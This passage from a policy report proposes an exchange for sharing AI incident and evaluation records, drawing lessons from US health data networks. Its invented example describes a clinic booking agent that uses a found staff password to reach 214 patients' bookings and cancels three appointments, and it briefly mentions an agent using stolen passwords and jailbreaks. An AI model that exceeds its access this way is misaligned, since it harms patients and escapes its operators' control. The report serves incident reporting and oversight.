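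Totals can still expose people. Suppose an analyst asks how many users mentioned self-harm and gets 17. A day later, after one known user has deleted an account, the answer is 16. A technique called differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each answer. In its common form, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε at 0.5:

√2 / 0.5 ≈ 2.8

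The method works well for common complaints but badly for rare, serious incidents, because a count of 4,000 would hardly change, while a count of four could easily come out as one or seven.

### One incident, three versions

Suppose that on 5 October 2026 a patient asks a Portuguese clinic's booking agent to move an appointment. The agent can't open the calendar, so it finds a nurse's password on an old help page and logs in. It can now see 214 patients' bookings, and cancels three to make room. One of the three patients waits nine more days for treatment. Clinic staff notice on 8 October and tell the American developer of the underlying model the next day. The booking software has a flaw that keeps old passwords working, which its vendor has not yet fixed.

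The table divides this invented case using the 15-field incident record proposed earlier.

| Field | Public | Other labs | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifier and revision | Shared identifier, revision 1 | Same | Same |
| 2. Reporter | A clinic in the EU | Same, reachable through the exchange | The clinic and a named contact |
| 3. System | Developer and model name | Adds exact version, tools and permissions | Adds the clinic's full configuration |
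| 4. Account | A booking agent used a staff login and cancelled three appointments | Adds each step the agent took | Adds what happened to patients A, B and C |
| 5. Setting | Public deployment | Same | Same |
| 6. Task and limits | Move one appointment; leave other patients' bookings alone | The relevant instructions, word for word | All the instructions |
| 7. Role of the AI system | Source | Same | Same |
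| 8. Control | Control incident | Same | Same |
| 9. Harm | Unauthorised access; delayed treatment | Same | Adds the medical facts needed to judge the delay |
| 10. Affected parties | More than 200 patients | 214 patients | Adds the clinic and country |
| 11. Occurrence | October 2026 | Same | Exact times |
| 12. Detection | By staff, after three days | Adds why monitoring missed it | Adds exact times |
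| 13. Notification | Developer told one day later | Same | Each party and exact time |
| 14. Cause and safeguards | The agent obtained a staff login | Adds that it found an old password online | Adds the software's name and the flaw |
| 15. Response and evidence | Agent withdrawn; clinic and developer hold the logs | Adds a description of a new test for this failure | Adds the test questions and a redacted transcript |

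The intervals in fields 12 and 13 let the public judge the delays without learning anyone's appointment date. No version names a patient, because a regulator can judge the incident without the names and ask the clinic for them if it needs them.

A member of the public has to trust the clinic's account of what it told the agent. Another lab can read the instruction and decide whether this was a control incident, but it can't tell whether its customers use the same booking software. The regulator can check nearly everything except what was deleted from the transcript, and it can demand the original to see that.

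The software vendor and the patients need information that none of these versions gives them. The vendor needs details of the flaw immediately to repair it. Under the GDPR, the clinic generally has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, and tell the patients if the risk to them is high. Once the vendor has repaired the flaw, the clinic can issue revision 2 and tell the other labs which software was involved.

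## Build the channel the records travel through

A record that a company is willing and allowed to share still needs a route to the people who can use it. Organisations can connect directly to each other, all connect to one central hub, or form a network of networks, in which several hubs pass records between their members.

If 20 organisations all want to exchange records directly, they need up to:

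20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links

Twenty members sharing records through one hub need 20 links, one each. If they split into four groups of five, each with its own hub, they need 20 links to the hubs and six between the hubs, or 26 in total. A 21st member would need only one link to join through a hub, compared with 20 to connect directly to every other member.

| | Direct links | Central hub | Network of networks |
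|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Each holder decides who gets what | The operator sets the rules for everyone | Each hub has its own rules, within a common contract |
| Cost | Rises steeply with each new member | One link per member, plus the hub's staff | One link per member, several hubs, and someone to run the contract |
| Failure | A broken link cuts off one pair | A broken hub cuts off all 190 pairs | A broken hub cuts off 85 pairs; the other 105 still work |
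| Security | Many connections to protect, no central store | One very attractive target | Members depend on other hubs to vet whoever asks for records |

A hub is a less attractive target if it stores only a short record of each incident and a note of who holds the logs.

### Hubs and networks in health care

The HITECH Act gave American states more than $500 million to set up health information exchanges, most of them hubs for a state or region. The grants ended in 2014. Adler-Milstein, Lin and Jha counted 106 working exchanges that year, down from 119 two years earlier, and only about half said they were financially viable. Many hospitals had joined while others were paying for the service, and did not value it enough to cover its costs.

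Software vendors built their own networks. In 2013 Cerner, McKesson, athenahealth and others founded CommonWell, which runs a central service that finds which members hold a patient's records. Epic, their largest rival, stayed out. Carequality followed in 2014. It consists mainly of a contract and technical rules that let existing networks query each other, and it stores no records. CommonWell and Carequality agreed to connect in 2016, but the nationwide link didn't open until late 2018.

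Congress had meanwhile called for a federal framework in the 2016 Cures Act. This became the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), which went live in December 2023 (Fierce Healthcare, *HHS announces new oversight measures for TEFCA, touts 1B health records exchanged*). TEFCA has 11 approved networks (Olsen, 2026, *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*). A hospital that joins one can reach the members of all the others. In June 2026 HHS announced that the number of records exchanged had grown from 10 million to more than a billion in less than a year. The health systems for veterans and the armed forces have since joined, and TEFCA now connects over 110,000 clinical sites (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care*).

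Everyone on TEFCA accepts the same core terms, and each request must state an approved purpose: treatment, payment, health care operations, public health, a decision about government benefits, or a patient's access to their own records. Members generally have to answer only treatment requests and requests from patients. Anyone who wants records for another reason is therefore tempted to label the request "treatment", and the hospital that answers can't see what happens to the record afterwards.

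### Epic and Particle Health

In March 2024 Epic accused Particle Health of letting some of its customers do that. Particle is a start-up that retrieves records through Carequality for its customers. Epic filed a formal dispute that focused on three of them, and it stopped answering requests from 34 customers, about a fifth of Particle's users. According to Epic (2024), one customer claimed to be treating patients while it gathered records for personal injury lawyers.

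Particle suspected that Epic had another motive, because Particle had started selling to health insurers, a market where Epic has a competing product. According to a federal judge's ruling on Particle's later lawsuit (Buchwald, 2025, *Memorandum and Order*), Particle alleges that Epic offered to restore customers' access only if they dropped Particle, and that Epic went from approving new Particle customers in under two days to taking more than a month in many cases.

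Carequality has a procedure for such disputes. A panel of members investigates, a steering committee decides, and either side can appeal to an advisory council (Carequality, 2024). The panel met 14 times, and the written decision came 196 days after Epic's complaint. Carequality found that two of the three customers had improperly given treatment as their reason for requesting records, and barred them for a year. The third could continue once it gave certain assurances. Particle had not disguised who was making the requests, and it had checked its customers, but its checks had missed false information. Carequality put Particle on a six-month corrective plan.

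Epic and Particle Health both accepted the outcome, according to Carequality's *Statement Regarding Conclusion of Implementer Disputes* (2024). Healthcare Finance News' *Particle Health, Epic resolve dispute but antitrust lawsuit continues* reports that both had to take corrective measures. Particle Health still describes all the allegations as "disproven", which is hard to reconcile with the finding on two of its customers.

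In September 2025 Buchwald dismissed five of the nine claims in Particle's antitrust suit but let the monopolisation claims proceed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*. At that stage the judge had to assume that Particle's factual allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't show that Epic broke the law. Epic could have been right about the false requests and still have used them to hurt a competitor.

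### Epic and Health Gorilla

In January 2026 Epic, another health IT company and three health systems sued Health Gorilla, one of TEFCA's approved networks, along with several of its customers. They allege that customers posed as healthcare providers to obtain nearly 300,000 records and marketed them to lawyers looking for clients. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* describes the warning signs in the complaint. One customer, RavillaMed, allegedly took more than 17,000 records in a month and sent back far fewer, which is unusual for a clinic that treats patients. Others allegedly uploaded useless documents to make it look as if they had treated patients.

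Health Gorilla rejects the allegations and says it suspended the connections as soon as it learned of them. It says it "willingly cooperated" with the networks' months-long investigation (HealthLeaders). It argues that Epic then bypassed the networks' mandatory dispute procedure and built the lawsuit on information Health Gorilla had volunteered, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*. If a court lets the suit go ahead, other networks may volunteer less in the next investigation.

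A requester's purpose can be hard to establish even afterwards. In March 2026 one defendant, GuardDog, agreed to a judgment stating that the patient care it had planned "did not happen" and that it had focused on supplying medical records to law firms. In the same agreement, it neither admitted nor denied the complaint's allegations (Awesome Capital (2026)). The court barred GuardDog from both networks and ordered it to delete the data, according to Epic's *Federal Court Enters Judgment and Issues Permanent Injunction Against GuardDog* (2026). But GuardDog's co-owner said in a joint press release with Health Gorilla that GuardDog's services were for treatment. Epic accused another defendant, SelfRx, of taking more than 100,000 records, then dropped the claims in June. SelfRx says it doesn't know who took them, according to Olsen's *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse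 lawsuit* (2026).

Patients have sued too. In August the U.S. Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation put nine of their cases before one judge in Florida and said it intended to add Epic's own suit (*Transfer Order*, 2026). The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists Epic's case as pending. The central question, whether Health Gorilla knew what its customers were doing, is still open.

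In June 2026, two and a half years after TEFCA opened, the government hired a contractor to check that the network's members follow its rules. The contract costs $1.28 million in its first year, according to Paubox. That is very little for a network of this size, so there seems to have been no good reason to wait.

### What to change for AI records

An AI exchange would have the same problem. A rival laboratory could claim to be investigating a similar failure when it wanted to learn how an unreleased model works. If members have to answer only requests made for "safety", they will describe all their own requests that way.

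The best remedy is for the hub to send every member the shared core of each incident record automatically, so that most requests are unnecessary and nobody has to give a reason for wanting the core. A member that needs more would name the incident, the fields it wants and the system it is trying to fix. The holder would see which organisation is asking, as well as which network passed the request on. A member could still give false answers, but they would be much easier to check than a one-word reason such as "treatment".

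A one-way flow of records drew attention to RavillaMed, but it would be a less useful sign here because a university or a hospital that an agent has harmed will legitimately take far more records than it supplies.

The exchange also needs a quick way to suspend a requester that comes under suspicion. A holder that could cut off requesters by itself could use that power against competitors, but if it had to keep answering requests for 196 days while a panel deliberated, the requester would already have the records by the time the panel decided. The hub's operator, which competes with neither side, could instead suspend the requester for ten working days, after which a panel would have to lift the suspension or extend it with written reasons. Ten days won't be enough for a full investigation, but it should be enough to decide whether one is needed.

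### The AI channels so far

The nearest thing to a working channel between laboratories is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute, which found no public evidence that xAI shares such information with other companies. The agreement covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards);
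- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

These categories suit attacks and dangerous abilities better than accidents. The break-in at Hugging Face would count as a capability of concern, but the visa applications don't fit any of the three well. The Forum also takes no part in mandatory reporting, so its members have to report to regulators separately.

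At a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Forum cautioned against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The worry is reasonable, because if a warning to other laboratories counted as proof that a company considered an event reportable, its lawyers would want to delay the warning until they finished their analysis. A law could prevent this by stating that a warning is not an admission that the event meets the legal threshold.

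American authorities have no shared channel for receiving AI incident reports. CISA accepts reports of cyberattacks, but a control incident that involves no attack, such as the visa applications, has no obvious federal recipient until Emil Michael's early-warning system exists.

ETSI notes that public incident databases lack a common way to find and exchange each other's records. Its AICIE directory is meant to supply one. Each entry gives the type, name and address of a resource, such as a database, and a contact for it. An entry can also point to another directory, so anyone can copy and host the list, and no single failure would destroy it. But the directory doesn't deliver records, check who is requesting them or confirm that a report arrived. And if the owner of a restricted database leaves the optional access field blank, the entry wrongly lists the database as open to the public.

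In Europe, a company using a high-risk system has to report an incident to the provider first, then to the importer or distributor and the national authorities. Any national authority that receives a report has to notify the Commission immediately. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, to be run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A company would file once, and the portal would pass the report to each authority that needs it.

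AI developers shouldn't plan around this portal yet. The proposal covers incidents under cybersecurity, data protection and financial rules, but not serious incidents under the AI Act. It is in a separate bill from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026, and would give ENISA 18 months from the law's entry into force to open the portal. An exchange can prepare by making its European reports easy for software to convert.

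### Events that cross borders

An AI agent can cause damage in ten countries before any of their authorities has read a report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor answers questions about AI's role, the harm, its spread across borders and whether it can be reversed, then escalates the incident, discards it or sends an alert.

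An incident skips most of the questions and goes straight to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt, when a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox. The proposal also groups minor incidents with the same cause, so that thousands of small harms can add up to one serious case.

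Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for psychological harm and deepfakes. Both of those cases led to escalation after grouping, although neither reached the required severity in any single category of harm, so the result seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement. The criteria also excluded an alleged ricin plot, which is somewhat concerning because the system gives weapons top priority.

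Some harms have no clear start or end date. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A system that escalated this harm whenever it was present would escalate constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud. A rise to 0.08% would mean about 70,000 more people a week, which other countries would want to know about even if nobody could identify a specific incident.

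An escalation also needs someone to receive it. Under the WHO's rules, each country has a contact point available at all hours. AI has no equivalent, and setting up contact points would be cheaper and quicker than agreeing on a treaty.

### A rollout order

For the 20 or so organisations likely to join first, a hub is the best choice. It should store the shared core of each record and leave full logs with their holders, who can send them directly to an investigator. Other hubs can connect later. The exchange could open in this order:

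1. *A contact list and a warning line.* These need no agreed schema and would be useful on the first day.
2. *Evaluation records.* Their owners have already published many of them, so mistakes in the new system would do little damage.
3. *Incident records from a few volunteers.* Two or three developers, a regulator and a public database can find out whether the core record works before anyone depends on it.
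4. *Reports to authorities.* Once the core is stable, software can turn it into each authority's form, which saves members work and gives others a reason to join.
5. *Requests for more detail.* These come late because they need the dispute procedure and an auditor.
6. *Links to other hubs and countries.* Each new hub brings in members that somebody else vetted, so the first hub should have its own rules working before it relies on another's.

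An urgent warning should go out before the 15-field incident record is complete. It needs only the sender, what is happening, what the recipient should do now, whom the recipient may tell, and a number to call. For example, a developer could warn a hosting company that the developer's test agent is using stolen passwords on the company's servers, and ask the company to cancel those passwords. If nobody acknowledges the message within an hour, the hub's staff should phone. The full record can follow within days, or sooner if the law requires it.

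An attacker could use a false warning to make a company shut down a healthy system. To guard against this, members can sign their messages digitally. When an outsider calls, staff should ring back on a number they have looked up themselves, since software can now imitate almost anyone's voice.

The warning line should accept reports from anyone, including people with no connection to an AI company. Members and regulators should receive the shared core and be able to request more, within the access tiers for sensitive material. Everyone else would get only the public version. For antitrust reasons, the hub should reject records that contain prices or launch dates.

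The regional health exchanges show the risk of relying on start-up grants without later funding. Suppose the hub costs $3 million a year and the five largest developers pay 80% of that. Each would owe $480,000, and the other 15 members would owe $40,000 each. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing. But losing one large developer would remove 16% of the budget, so the hub should hold a year's costs in reserve, and governments that use the records should contribute too. Members that pay more should not get more votes. The hub shouldn't charge per report or per request, since a fee on reports would discourage reporting.

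Members also need to get something back for their reports. Some patient safety organisations saw no gain in reporting to the national database. An AI developer that files a report should immediately receive a timestamped receipt, which it can use to show that it met a deadline. Within a couple of days, it should get a list of similar incidents and the repairs that worked. When someone later finds the cause or a better repair, the hub should tell everyone who reported the same failure. An engineer who quickly learns how another company fixed the problem will probably report the next incident without being reminded.

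## Test the exchange and measure whether anyone uses it

Before members rely on the hub, someone has to check that a record still means the same thing when it arrives. In a similar check, American health software had to produce patient summaries in a standard format to be certified for the federal payment programme. Many certified products still produced summaries that other software could not use reliably.

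### What certification missed

D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014), in *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, collected 91 sample summaries from 21 health software products, most of them certified. In one summary from each product, they checked seven kinds of data, such as allergies and test results. They found 615 errors and variations, about 29 per product, even though they counted each problem only once per kind of data.

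Some of the variations were harmless to a human reader, such as 12 ways of writing a telephone number, but others were dangerous. One summary had the code for penicillin next to the word "codeine", so software reading the code and a doctor reading the word would base their actions on different drugs.

The official validator, a program that checks a file against the standard, found no errors in 10 of the 21 summaries. D'Amore and colleagues also ran a scoring tool that checks codes and units, and the average score was 63%. The results were uncorrelated because the validator checked structure and the scoring tool mostly checked meaning. Several vendors said they had concentrated on passing the validator. One of the researchers wrote the scoring tool, so the 63% partly reflects that researcher's view of good practice. But the samples came from volunteers and described fictional patients, so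 real summaries were probably worse.

The US government accused one large vendor, eClinicalWorks, of cheating on the certification test. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* (2017), certified software had to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but the company allegedly typed the 16 codes used in the test directly into its program instead. The software also allegedly didn't let customers move their data to another vendor, as required. The company and some of its staff settled for $155 million, and no court decided whether they were liable. A former New York City software technician started the case as a whistleblower and received about $30 million.

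If an AI exchange tested everyone with the same published records, companies could build software that handles only those records. The exchange should publish some examples for practice, then draw the real test records at random from a large private pool after a company has submitted its software.

### Testing with partners and in real use

Health IT organisations later added content tests. The Sequoia Project, which supports several exchange networks, started one in February 2018. *How Carequality, The Sequoia Project, and eHealth Exchange Support the Interoperable Exchange* lists the problems the test was meant to address, including optional fields and inconsistent codes. D'Amore led a second study, of more than 50 certified products, and wrote in Chief Healthcare Executive that many of the earlier problems had improved but some remained.

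Connectathons like HL7's catch mistakes that a company can't easily find alone. Suppose a programmer thinks "date of detection" means the date the company finished its review. The company's software will write the wrong date, read it back the same way and pass every internal test. Exchanging records with a second company's software will reveal the mistake. The weakness of these events is that engineers are there to fix whatever breaks, while customers who later install the software won't have that help.

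The Cures Act therefore required vendors to test certified products in actual use and publish the results every year. Handley, Farlese and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate*, read eight leading vendors' 2022 and 2023 reports on sending and receiving patient summaries and judged that none showed whether exchange worked. Most vendors gave totals, such as the number of messages sent, but totals can't show how often exchange succeeded unless the number of attempts is also known. A million successful messages would be a 99% success rate out of 1.01 million attempts, but only 50% out of two million.

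That verdict seems harsh on athenahealth, which reported both successes and failures, so a reader can work out a rate. But each vendor chose its own measure, so nobody could compare their results. The bodies that certify the software checked only that the reports were complete, and Handley and colleagues point out that the vendors are those bodies' customers. From 2027, vendors will have to report measures that the government has defined.

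### From sending records to using them

The latest federal figures show that most American hospitals now exchange records. They come from *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026).

| Share of hospitals that | 2015 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send records | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| Receive records | 65% | 87% | 93% |
| Find outside records | 52% | 84% | 94% |
| Integrate them into their own system | 38% | 78% | 79% |
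| Do all four | 26% | 70% | 76% |

Integration was already at 79% in 2022 and has barely changed since. The rate for finding records rose ten percentage points between 2023 and 2025, so hospitals can now locate many records that they can't easily use.

Clinicians are more likely to use outside records often when their hospitals exchange records routinely. In ONC's *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals* (2024), 70% of the hospitals that exchanged records routinely said their clinicians often used outside information, compared with 26% of those that exchanged records only sometimes.

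Doctors themselves are less positive. *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians* (Everson, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 8,122 doctors and asked half of them about medication lists from other organisations. Only 32% often received the lists automatically, 21% also found them easily, and 13% could also easily reconcile them with their own records. Across all types of information, 8% to 19% of doctors reported that every step often went well.

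The gap between 76% of hospitals and 13% of doctors exaggerates the problem, because a hospital counts if it exchanges records at least sometimes. When Everson and colleagues also counted doctors who answered "sometimes", the doctors' figures rose to between 40% and 61%. Their simulation is more useful for designing an exchange. In it, if 20 percentage points more doctors automatically received medication lists and nothing else improved, the share with a good experience would rise by one percentage point. An AI exchange could similarly deliver thousands of incident records to engineers who have no quick way to find the few they need.

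Establishing whether health information exchange improves care is harder. *Outcomes From Health Information Exchange* (Hersh, Totten and colleagues, 2015) reviewed research published from 1990 to February 2015 and found 34 studies of outcomes. These generally reported fewer repeat laboratory tests and scans, lower emergency department costs and fewer hospital admissions. The effect on readmissions was weaker. No study measured deaths or illness, and none identified harms.

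The reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. Most of the studies either looked back at existing data or asked people what effects they had noticed, according to HealthExec's *Study calls for more research on health data exchange*. *Usage and Effect of Health Information Exchange* (Rudin, Motala and colleagues, 2014) found 12 studies that tested a hypothesis about exchange, and it also rated their evidence as low quality.

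Studies like these can overstate the benefits of exchange if well-run hospitals join first, or understate them if doctors look up outside records mainly for their most complicated patients. Later research cited in *Integrated Health Record Viewers and Reduction in Duplicate Medical Imaging* links exchange to fewer readmissions in Florida and fewer repeat scans for back pain, but it is observational too. It is reasonable to believe that exchange prevents some repeat tests, but the belief that it saves lives still rests mostly on common sense.

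### Check the file, then send it out and back

The first test for an AI exchange is to validate every record against the schema. The validator also needs testing with deliberately broken records, which it should reject. Where possible, it should also check that the values in a record make sense together. A record is wrong if it dates the notification before the detection, or has "yes" for death and "neither" for harm, even if every field has the right format.

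Next, company A sends 20 invented records to company B. B loads them into its own database, exports them and sends them back. A then compares the two versions field by field. Each incident record has 15 fields, so this takes 300 comparisons.

Some differences are acceptable. For example, the time in a record of the false homicide tip can come back converted to UTC, which changes the date to the next day but still gives the same moment. The test fails if the offset from UTC is missing, because the time is then ambiguous, or if "withheld" comes back as a blank.

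B could pass by storing A's file and sending it back unchanged, without interpreting the records. B should therefore also answer questions from its own database, such as how many of the 20 incidents involved unauthorised access and which one A reported most recently. A should then send a correction to one record and check that B still counts 20 incidents.

### Ten incidents, two coders

Software can carry a code perfectly when the people choosing it disagree about what it means. To check this, a laboratory and a regulator should each read the same accounts of ten incidents and fill in the coded fields without consulting each other. Suppose they get these results for the field that separates control incidents from near misses:

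| | Regulator: control incident | Regulator: near miss | Regulator: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: control incident | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Laboratory: near miss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Laboratory: neither | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

They agree on 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 incidents, or 80%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If each had assigned its codes at random, in the same proportions, they would have agreed on:

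(0.5 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.36

Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining, non-lucky agreement that they achieved:

(0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction for chance matters most for rare events. Suppose each organisation says that one of the ten incidents caused a death, but they pick different incidents. They again agree on eight out of ten. Chance agreement is now (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance, even though the raw agreement is the same 80% that looked good for control incidents.

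Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure. The 95% margin on the 0.69 is roughly 0.4 either way, and reducing it to 0.12 would take about 100 incidents. Ten are still enough to find a bad definition. The two organisations should discuss the incidents they coded differently, rewrite the definition and try again with ten new incidents, because reusing the old ones would test their memory of the discussion.

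Government institutes have already run into this problem with AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on a test by institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission. Annotators read transcripts of what an agent had done and decided whether it had behaved safely. They disagreed about whether the same transcript showed harm, and about whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some annotators forced every case into "pass" or "fail", while others readily chose "not applicable", so an exchange needs a written rule for when to use "unknown".

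AI judges did not solve the problem. They disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In some cases, an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed it for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished. Newer models may do better, but an exchange should give an AI coder the same ten-incident test before trusting its codes.

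### Rerun a test from its record

For evaluation records, the equivalent check is to give one evaluator's record to a second evaluator, who reruns the test without talking to the first. The second evaluator writes down every question they would have liked to ask. Each question points to a missing or unclear field.

Such a rerun might produce different scores, as the institutes' first joint exercise did. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had American, British and Singaporean teams test Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test.

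The teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the repair, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The 14-field evaluation record proposed earlier would have included the length limit but not the extraction method. Field 7, on the metric, should include the extraction method too.

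On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, largely because the teams chose different prompts. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt. None of the scores was a mistake, but anyone reproducing one would need the exact prompt.

Agent tests can go wrong in more ways. In the later exercise, three of the participants ran two sets of hacking tasks. Seah and colleagues found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. An evaluator who fixed the name without reporting it would get a better score and might credit the model for the improvement. The record should therefore link to an exact copy of the environment and list its known faults.

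Even a faithful rerun will give a somewhat different score. One model had mixed results on 45 of 79 tasks, solving each in some attempts and failing it in others. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five is a sensible minimum for a rerun. The two evaluators should agree beforehand how large a difference they will accept, then compare results task by task. Every Eval Ever's converters make this comparison possible across different harnesses.

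The exercise also gives an unintended reason to share the underlying results. The analysis in the report by Seah and colleagues finds that a higher temperature hurt Model E and left Model F largely unaffected, but the recommendations reverse the two models. The analysis is probably right, since the charts support it, but a reader with only the recommendations would adjust the wrong model.

### Measures of success, and how to game them

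The number of records exchanged is a poor measure of success. TEFCA's count of a billion records doesn't show that a doctor read any of them, and a rise in AI incident reports could mean more incidents or more honest reporting. The four measures below are better, but a company under pressure could make each one look good without improving anything.

| Measure | How to game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
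| Median time from detection to notice | Call the event "detected" only after a long review, or send a notice with nothing in it | Count from the first message or log entry that flagged the event; ask recipients whether they could act on the notice |
| Completeness: share of applicable fields with a usable value | Guess, or choose "other" | Count "unknown", "withheld" and "other" separately; compare a random sample with the logs |
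| Duplicates: share of matching reports that the hub links | Link everything that looks similar | Add known matches and near-matches to a copy of the database, and count both kinds of error |
| Fixes adopted elsewhere: share of affected members that repair the same weakness within 90 days | Declare the company unaffected, or change a policy and leave the software alone | Rerun a test for the failure at a sample of members, including some that said they were unaffected |

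Suppose an engineer flags a transcript on 1 March, a committee confirms the incident on 25 March, and the company tells the victim on 27 March. The delay in telling the victim is two days if counted from the committee's decision, but 26 days if counted from the engineer's message.

An accurate notification time can still mislead because it leaves out the delay before detection. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip fairly soon after finding it, but most of the delay came before the discovery. A company that rarely searches its transcripts could have an excellent notification time because it detects only the incidents that victims report to it. The hub should publish the time from occurrence to detection alongside the time from detection to notification, and say how much each company searched.

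Adoption of fixes elsewhere is the most important of the four measures, since preventing repeats is the main reason to share incidents. It is also the hardest to attribute to the exchange, because a member might have made the repair anyway after reading about the incident in the news.

The hub could run a modest experiment to test whether a phone call makes members more likely to fix a problem. Every member would get every warning and every lesson. For each lesson that isn't urgent, the hub would choose half of the members at random and have an engineer phone them to explain the repair. With 20 members and 40 such lessons a year, the hub would have 800 cases to compare. These cases are not fully independent, because a careful company will fix most things whether or not anyone phones. Drawing a new half for each lesson would reduce much of this problem, since each company would be phoned about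 some lessons and not others. The experiment would test the phone call and not the exchange as a whole, but it would provide better evidence than most of the 34 health studies did, and it would require little beyond the engineer's time.
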